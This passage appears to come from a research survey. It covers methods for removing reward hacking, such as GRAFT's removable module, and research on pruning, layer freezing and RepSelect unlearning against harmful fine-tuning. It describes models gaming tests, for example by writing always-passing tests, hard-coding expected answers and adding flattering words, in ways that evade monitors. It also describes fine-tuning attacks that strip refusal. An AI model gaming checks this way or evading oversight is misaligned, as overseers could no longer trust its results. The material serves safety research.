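A developer can penalise attempts that a monitor flags as hacks, but this can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues ranked their comparison models by measures a developer could see. The top-ranked model had been trained with a penalty and hacked in 28% of its attempts. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's flags to decide which parameters learn from each attempt.

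### One training step

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small adapters to every layer. The first stays in use after training, so it counts as part of the base model. The second is the module, which the developer removes before deployment. For an input x, the feed-forward part of a layer computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the kept adapter and g_F is the module. Each adapter is a group of new neurons:

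g(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

W_gate and W_up are the incoming weights, W_down contains the outgoing weights, and SiLU is an activation function that outputs 0 when its input is 0. W_down starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first.

LoRA adapters separated reward hacking less well than adapters with their own neurons, which can learn different things from the same attempt. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, both would receive the same gradient from every attempt that updates both. LoRA restricts each Δ to low rank, where Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of this effect.

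In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, a step starts with 16 attempts at each problem, all made with both adapters on. The environment assigns the rewards and the monitor flags some of the attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, then scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. GRAFT changes the baseline for that comparison:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) / spread of all rewards

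Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn 1, and a failed attempt earns 0. The two unflagged attempts would score 0.25 and −0.75 against the overall average of 0.75, before the division. The kept adapter learns only from those two, so most of its training would push it away from its own attempts. They score 0.5 and −0.5 against the unflagged average of 0.5, so the scores cancel out.

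Attempts the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters, while flagged ones update only the module, with a doubled gradient. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would receive about half the usual reinforcement, so the monitor would again act as a mild penalty.

### The anchor environment

In these steps, the kept adapter always runs with the module, which the developer will later remove. The base model never attempts a task without the module, so training can't correct the mistakes it would make alone. Useful skill can also end up in the module, because honest solutions update both adapters.

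The one-weight example shows the problem if a target of 1 now stands for a correct solution. Training both weights from zero ends at w = 0.5 and s = 0.5, so removing the module leaves an output of only 0.5. If some examples run with the module off, they push w towards 1, and only w = 1 and s = 0 fit the examples both with and without the module.

GRAFT therefore adds attempts from a second environment, the anchor, in which the module is off and only the kept adapter learns. The anchor should offer no opportunity to hack, because rewarding a hack there would train it directly into the base model. For Qwen3-8B, the anchor consisted of LeetCode programming problems, with 64 anchor attempts for every 1,024 in the main environment.

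The evidence that anchoring is necessary comes from much smaller models. Without the anchor, performance after removal fell to nearly zero in two of six toy environments and below the original model's level in another. Anchoring made no significant difference with Qwen3-8B, which solved 77.8% of the problems without it and 79.2% with it. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make the anchor important for Qwen3-8B too.

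### Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic game

The main environment comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by making the test always pass, or by changing the numbers or the target. Because a program can check the arithmetic exactly, researchers know which passing answers are hacks.

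The monitor detected tests that always pass but missed other kinds of hack. With both adapters on, the trained model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of its attempts. After Ward and colleagues removed the module, the total hack rate averaged 1.6% over eight runs, compared with 4.7% for the original model. The solve rate was 16 to 19 percentage points higher than the original model's, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The 19-point difference comes from an appendix, which gives averages of 79.2% after removal and 60.2% for the original model.

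In a control experiment without routing, two adapters both learned from every attempt, and one was then removed. The remaining model still hacked in about 22% of its attempts. Discarding half of the new parameters is therefore not enough to remove the behaviour, and the low rate under GRAFT depends on the flags directing hacks into the module.

The experiment provides less evidence about hacks the monitor can't detect. These hardly appeared during training, even with both adapters on, because the model was already earning its reward through hacks the monitor recognised and had little to gain from finding others. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. The base model may be free of the undetected hacks only because it had almost no examples of them to learn from.

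### Six toy environments

The toy environments test this more directly, because in some of them the model used undetected hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, and monitored each environment with a simple rule.

| Task | Hack that earns extra reward | The monitor misses it when |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Other words separate the repeats |
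| Add two numbers | Adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" | "Indeed" is absent |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Commas or other tokens separate the entries |
| Answer questions about objects | Adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" | "Indeed" is the only such word |
| Answer questions about cities | Adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" | "Indeed" is absent |
| Answer in a given persona's setting | Adding flattering words | "Beautiful" is absent |

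In the object questions, "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1 points, while the plain answer earns 1.0, but only the first is flagged. When flagged answers were penalised or filtered out, the resulting models hacked almost only in undetected ways. GRAFT models with both adapters on hacked in both detected and undetected ways. After the module was removed, they hacked less than models trained with any other tested method and still performed better on the real task than before training.

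The module can therefore learn hacks that nobody flagged. This may be because it works like an inoculation adapter. Absorption may also contribute, but the evidence for it is weak here. In exploratory toy runs, gradient size did not clearly distinguish the two adapters, although it had in the bilingual model.

GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it was designed to detect. In some environments, though, hacking in the base model declined only after the combined model's reward had stopped rising, so a developer who stopped training as soon as the reward levelled off would have removed the module too early.

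### Hacks that remain and skills that disappear

Removing the module fails when its hacks are too unlike the undetected ones. In the addition task, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after removal when the experiment reversed which words the monitor could detect. The same reversal did little harm in the city and persona tasks, where, according to Ward and colleagues, enough of the hacks remained detectable.

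The starting rates may partly explain this. Before training, the model hacked in 14.7% of its addition answers, and about four fifths of those hacks contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor would have missed most of the hacks. But about four fifths of the initial hacks in the object questions were also undetectable, and GRAFT worked there, so the starting share can't be the whole explanation.

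GRAFT can also fail when the model hacks so often that it doesn't practice the real task. In one version of the sorting environment, the prompt gave no obvious sign of whether copying would earn a reward, and the model copied the list every time. Training therefore had no sorted lists to reinforce, so the base model could not learn to sort. A penalty worked slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

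Even where GRAFT removes the hacks, the base model often performs worse on the real task than a model trained with a penalty, probably because removing the module also removes some of the skill. GRAFT's advantage also depends on how often hacking is rewarded. When only half of the arithmetic prompts allowed hacking, and the model was told in the other half that edits to the test would be ignored, all methods reached about the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting reduced hacking as much as GRAFT did.

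### Supervised training with Qwen3-32B

Ward and colleagues also applied GRAFT to the Qwen3-32B programming sessions they had used to test inoculation adapters. This was supervised training on sessions written by other models, so GRAFT could not work by preempting exploration. They labelled a random fifth of the hacking sessions and used 1% of the unlabelled data, which still contained hacks, as the anchor.

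The clearest result came from a prompt that told the model to look for ways around the test. The original model hacked in roughly 30% of the 99 test tasks, as did a model trained with every hacking session filtered out. A model with two unrouted adapters hacked in about 80% after one was removed, while the GRAFT model hacked in none. With so few tasks, the GRAFT model's true rate could be as high as 3%.

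Cleanly removing the module would only return the hacking rate to the original model's, so a lower rate needs another explanation. The kept adapter may have learned to counteract the module on honest sessions, which would leave the base model unusually unlikely to hack once the module was gone, like the overshoot in the one-weight example. The paper doesn't test this. It notes that ignoring an explicit instruction to hack may be undesirable in practice.

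Without that prompt, hacking stayed below about 5% for most methods, including the unrouted control. The control also solved more tasks than GRAFT, so this comparison is no evidence that routing helped in ordinary use.

### Routing without labels

Every version of GRAFT needs a monitor or labels for at least some hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post from the same year by the pseudonymous researcher wassname, describes an attempt to do without them. The method derives a vector from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, much as in preventative steering, and uses the vector's direction to classify new solutions.

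In early results, the method removed all measured hacking, but so did an unrelated direction derived from vampires and werewolves. The training batches included hacks written by another model but no honest solutions from that model, so the classifier could separate hacks from honest solutions by who had written them.

When Qwen3-4B produced all the attempts itself, no label-free direction worked well. The best scored 0.45 on a metric that mainly penalises false alarms, which would send honest solutions into the module. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. According to the post, earlier gradient routing papers had tested missing labels but not wrong ones.

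The author then dropped the classifier and gave two LoRA adapters different starting values, one pointing towards the hacking direction and one pointing away from it. Every attempt updated both adapters. The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529, which fell to 0.195 when the author reset the hacking adapter to its starting values.

That is a reduction of about 63%, but a control with the directions reversed ended at 0.22. The evaluation used only 32 prompts, so the small difference between the two results is weak evidence that the direction mattered. Much of the reduction may come from undoing half of the training, as in GRAFT's unrouted control. The post reports only partial success.

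### Switching the discarded adapter back on

The tests with both adapters on show what happens if someone restores the module immediately after training. Ward and colleagues also tested the module alone on the original model, without the kept adapter, but they report the rate only in a plot. That configuration matters because the original model stayed frozen throughout, so anyone with the module's file (about 57 megabytes at two bytes per parameter) could attach it to the public Qwen3-8B.

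They also tried the arithmetic-trained model in two other programming environments, and it could edit the tests in both. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems. The hack rates in the last row are sums of the rates for the paper's separate categories.

| Model | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval solved | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
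| GRAFT, module on | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, module removed | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Two unrouted adapters, one removed | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |

With the module on, the model mostly hard-coded the visible test's expected answers into its LeetCode solutions. It could not have learned this from the arithmetic game, where each problem has only one instance and no hidden tests. The module's effect therefore extends beyond the hack learned in that game, and reactivating it could produce hacks its developer never saw in training. However, the original model already hard-coded expected answers 8.8% of the time, so the module may be strengthening an existing tendency.

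The module's effect depends on the setting. In a LeetCode version where the model could see the tests but not edit them, the model with the module hard-coded the answers 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the original model. But in four other variants, whose prompts differed more from the training format, the module raised hacking by no more than about 2 percentage points. Testing only one of these variants would have made a working module appear to have no effect. Removing the module in these variants lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so it also contained some useful skill.

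### Reinforcement learning after removal

Ward and colleagues did not train any model further after removing the module, so GRAFT's resistance to relearning is untested. Nothing in the method suggests that this resistance would be strong. During training, the module takes the updates from flagged hacks and makes other hacks less rewarding to discover, but removing it ends both effects.

In a new run, a model that hacks 1.6% of the time would produce roughly 16 hacks in a batch of 1,024 attempts, compared with about 48 from the original Qwen3-8B. Those hacks would be rewarded, so reinforcement learning could still strengthen hacking from the first batch. The delivered model's greater skill might slow this, because a hack earns no more than an honest solution that also passes.

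Khalifa and colleagues also found that a model that rarely hacks at first can later hack often. Their Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack when they trained it with reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions from another model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. It still almost never hacked at first, but further reinforcement learning raised the rate to a peak of 80–90%. If a small amount of hacking leaked into the adapter that GRAFT keeps, it might have a similar effect, although that model would not have copied complete hacks in the same way.

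How a developer removes the module could also matter. For the Qwen3-32B tests, Ward and colleagues merged both adapters into the model's ordinary layers and switched the module off by zeroing only W_down. The incoming weights remained, so the module could still be trained, like a LoRA adapter in which only B is zero. Fine-tuning all of this model's weights on reward hacks could partly reactivate the module as well as teach the base model to hack. Deleting the module's 64 neurons from each layer would prevent the module from being reactivated.

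## Parts identified only after training

Gradient routing limits which parameters can learn a behaviour during training. Researchers can also start from a finished model, look for the parts most closely tied to a behaviour, and then remove them or protect them from change. Ordinary training does not confine a behaviour to one part of the model, so the parts they find may be only some of those that could produce it.

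### Pruned neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested removal in DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but the 12 layers it lists match the smallest version, which has about 124 million. The researchers first trained each model to mark the names of people, places, organizations and other entities, using three passes over about 15,000 news sentences.

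The researchers chose place names as the concept to remove. For every neuron, they compared the average activation on place names with the average on other words. They ranked the neurons by this difference, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model on the same task again. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines the share of the model's marked names that are correct with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

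| Model and pruned neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | After two passes | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT's performance collapsed after pruning, then recovered almost completely within two passes of retraining. Before pruning, layer 6, the last layer, held 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names, and layer 4 held 14%. After retraining, layer 6 held 9% and layer 4 held 20%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 these neurons became more evenly spread across layers. Part of this shift follows directly from the pruning, because the most responsive neurons, which it removed, were concentrated in the upper layers.

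One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining it responded to "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight it responded to both "Maltese" and "Bronze". Lo and colleagues suggest that a concept tends to move to neurons that already represented something similar, but caution that the relationship is loose.

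The pruning was not very precise. DistilBERT's F1 fell by 95% on place names and by 96% overall, so the damage extended to the whole task. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons, so the ranking evidently did not pick out the neurons that mattered most. The retraining was also extensive, at two passes over the full dataset, or two thirds of the original fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that other neurons can learn the task, but it doesn't show much about how little data a removed concept needs to return.

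*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a test with far less data, in which the researchers pruned the weights they had linked to producing harmful content, then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples. This partly restored harmful answers. When the researchers also supplied the opening of each answer, the unpruned models had a median harmfulness score of 9. More of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4, meaning they were coherent but of no practical use. They had expected some recovery because they believe pruning impairs the production of harmful text but leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

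### Freezing the layers where refusal is found

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can freeze the parts it wants to protect. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tried this with individual neurons that seemed critical to safety. Freezing them preserved safety only when the fine-tuning data had 10 examples and the researchers froze more than half of the neurons. They suggest that fine-tuning can create alternative pathways around frozen neurons. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reports more success from freezing a block of neighbouring middle layers, which largely preserved refusal when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary or backdoored data.

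In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing on six chat models from four families, against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen. For each attack, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for three passes on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and repeated every setting three times.

To find where refusal had broken down, researchers ran the original and attacked models side by side on the same text. They replaced the attacked model's hidden state at one layer with the original's, for the request and every token of the answer. The later layers, which still contained the attack's changes, then produced the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B attacked with 100 harmful examples, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful requests, while replacing it at layer 15 restored refusal for 77–91%.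 The other models had similarly abrupt transitions at other depths.

Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to the estimated transition and repeated the attack with 100 examples. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a standard refusal phrase. They separately used Meta's classifier Llama Guard to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The ranges cover three runs.

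| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | First 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | First 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | First 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
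| Qwen2.5-14B | First 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | First 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Explicit refusal disappeared in every model, even in Yi-1.5-9B with five sixths of its layers frozen. But the refusal score alone understates the benefit of freezing, because answers became less harmful in every model. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of the network had almost no such effect, so the choice of layers made some difference.

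The result was similar when the attacker trained all the weights in the unfrozen layers instead of an adapter. Lee and colleagues also froze the blocks that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* recommended for four other models, and refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. They attribute the disagreement to the training data, because they used harmful requests and answers while the earlier paper used ordinary or backdoored data. However, the earlier paper also includes a test on harmful data, so this may not fully explain the disagreement.

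### Where the damage goes

When Lee and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. It had to move above layer 17, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and swapping their states changes nothing. But restoring the original state at layers 18, 21 and 24 also failed, although the attacker could change all three. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved the transition to layer 29 or 30. When only layers 0 to 5 were frozen, the attacker could still change layer 15, and the transition stayed there. In the other five models, the transition ended two to nine layers above the frozen block.

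They also copied states in the opposite direction, from the attacked Llama model into the original. At layer 28, this cut the original's refusal rate from at least 93% to 0%, while states from a model with a harmless adapter left it at 78–85%. The upper layers had therefore become able to suppress refusal, with the lower layers unchanged.

The one-weight example needs a second base weight to show how this can happen. Suppose a model would comply fully unless the weights p and q hold it back:

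f = (1 + p + q)·x

As before, x is 1, an output of 1 is fully harmful, and the step size is 0.1. The safe model has p = −1 and q = 0, so a search for the source of refusal would correctly find p. If an attacker can train both weights towards a harmful target of 1, each rises by 0.5. If the provider freezes p, q rises by 1 and cancels it, so the model no longer refuses even though p is unchanged.

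Freezing p slows the attack, so the output reaches 0.9 after 22 steps instead of 11. In the paper, a run on five examples has about six steps. After that many steps, the output here is 0.74 with both weights free and 0.47 with p frozen. A run on 100 examples has 75 steps, after which both outputs are above 0.99. Lee and colleagues observed similar compensation in Llama. As they froze more layers, the total size of the attack's changes fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change in each matrix the attacker could still train rose to 157%.

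When only the last layer was trainable, the attack still reduced refusal to 13% or less in four models. Refusal stayed higher in the two OLMo models, at 66–73% in the smaller one and 90–96% in the larger. In Qwen2.5-14B, refusal almost disappeared, but at most 3% of the answers were unsafe. When only the bottom four layers were trainable, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in the six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe.

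Replacing a hidden state shows that the rest of the model can still refuse when it receives the right input, but not that an attacker has to change the layers below that point. Similarly, locating knowledge in a model doesn't necessarily show where to change it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on factual editing in which the layer where researchers located a fact was not the best layer for changing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions where researchers had located it.

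Training with a built-in module limits what the base model initially learns, though the model can still learn the behaviour later. Freezing also lacks the main benefit of a security vector, because the error on harmful examples remains for the other layers to correct.

### Accidental contamination and deliberate attacks

Freezing worked well when there were very few harmful examples. After an attack with five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0–5% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 91–96% with its first 18 layers frozen. It refused only 16–24% when the top 18 layers were frozen instead. The example with p and q can't explain this difference because it treats both weights alike. Llama's protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept 95–98% of its refusals, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of theirs.

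Lee and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a customer's file of 100 examples is mostly useful but contains some harmful material:

| Harmful examples in the file | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, 18 layers frozen | Unsafe answers, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

The protected model also learned the customer's task. With five harmful examples in the file, its loss on new task examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, almost as low as without freezing. Freezing is therefore useful to a provider whose customers include a few harmful examples by mistake, but a deliberate attacker can add more.

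It is unclear whether the limit depends on the share of harmful examples or on their number, because every file had 100 examples and 5% always meant five. In a file of 10,000 examples, 5% would be 500 harmful ones. The models stopped refusing after training on 100 in the purely harmful runs, so 5% may not be safe for larger files.

A provider can also look for the damage after fine-tuning by subtracting the original weights from the new ones and removing the strongest patterns in the difference. Lee and colleagues found these patterns with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by size. Removing the two largest directions restored refusal to 76–100% in four models when the attack had been short and had changed only the attention matrices. In Llama, the same repair restored refusal to only 34% after an attack that trained an adapter on more matrices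 for eight passes. Refusal after the repair was 0% when an attacker had deliberately spread the changes over many directions.

### RepSelect

Some edits made after training are much harder to reverse. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) argues that most unlearning methods fail because they change the same directions in the model that an attacker's fine-tuning changes back. The paper analyses the main directions in the activations of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology text. The top 50 received 34% of the changes that the attacker's fine-tuning made along the analysed directions, and 33–41% of those that other unlearning methods made. These directions mostly represent common words and broad subjects, so changing them also damages the model's general abilities.

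RepSelect avoids them. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the unwanted data so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly. With the adapter attached, it calculates the weight changes that would make the model worse at that data. It then weakens the part of those changes that lies along the strongest directions. For an activation a, the rule is

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

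The sum covers the 512 strongest directions vᵢ, each with strength λᵢ, and λ_min is the smallest of those strengths. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512, the rule keeps a tenth of the component along it. RepSelect applies the same rule to the gradients at the layer's output, changes the weights in a single step and discards the adapter.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models, using three sets of knowledge and two unwanted tendencies, sycophancy and advice on abusing animals. Each method could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text only up to a fixed limit. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes on related data that excluded the test items. The table shows the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token of the correct answer on questions about hazardous biology. NPO, which trains the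 model to make the unwanted text less likely, was the strongest competing method in this test.

| State of the model | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |

After the attack on hazardous facts, the probability was still 13 percentage points lower with RepSelect and 2 points lower with NPO. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%. An attacker who knew the method and trained only in the directions it uses raised the probability to no more than 2.7%.

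This is strong evidence that the tested facts do not return when a model learns related ones. But the attacker never trained the model on those facts, so the test does not measure how easily someone who has them could teach them to the model again. The attack was also small, with 282 short texts that probably totaled fewer than 30,000 tokens, compared with about half a million in the attack on GRAM.

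In the knowledge tests, the attacker's data also came from the text RepSelect had used for unlearning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends keeping the two sets separate, since a developer won't normally have the attacker's examples. Sondej and colleagues kept them separate in the tests on the two tendencies, where the protection was weaker. The original Llama model gave the tokens in harmful answers about animals an average probability of 15.6%. RepSelect lowered this to 12.8%, but the attack raised it to 17.8%, higher than before unlearning.

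Sondej and colleagues put the remaining reduction on the animal dataset at 13%, compared with an attacked model that had no unlearning. They point out that a 13% reduction per token would make a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely. But a model can give the same harmful advice in many other words, so this is weak evidence of how often it would give such advice.

The earlier comparisons between built-in modules and unlearning used RMU and MaxEnt, which are easier to reverse. RepSelect resisted relearning better than RMU in every combination, so a built-in module's advantage over the best edits may be smaller than those comparisons suggest. Sondej and colleagues did not test RepSelect against gradient routing or data filtering. RepSelect is practical because it works on an existing model and takes 5 to 20 minutes. But it leaves no module to switch back on, so a provider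 that wanted to give a vaccine laboratory the removed capability would have to keep a copy of the original model.
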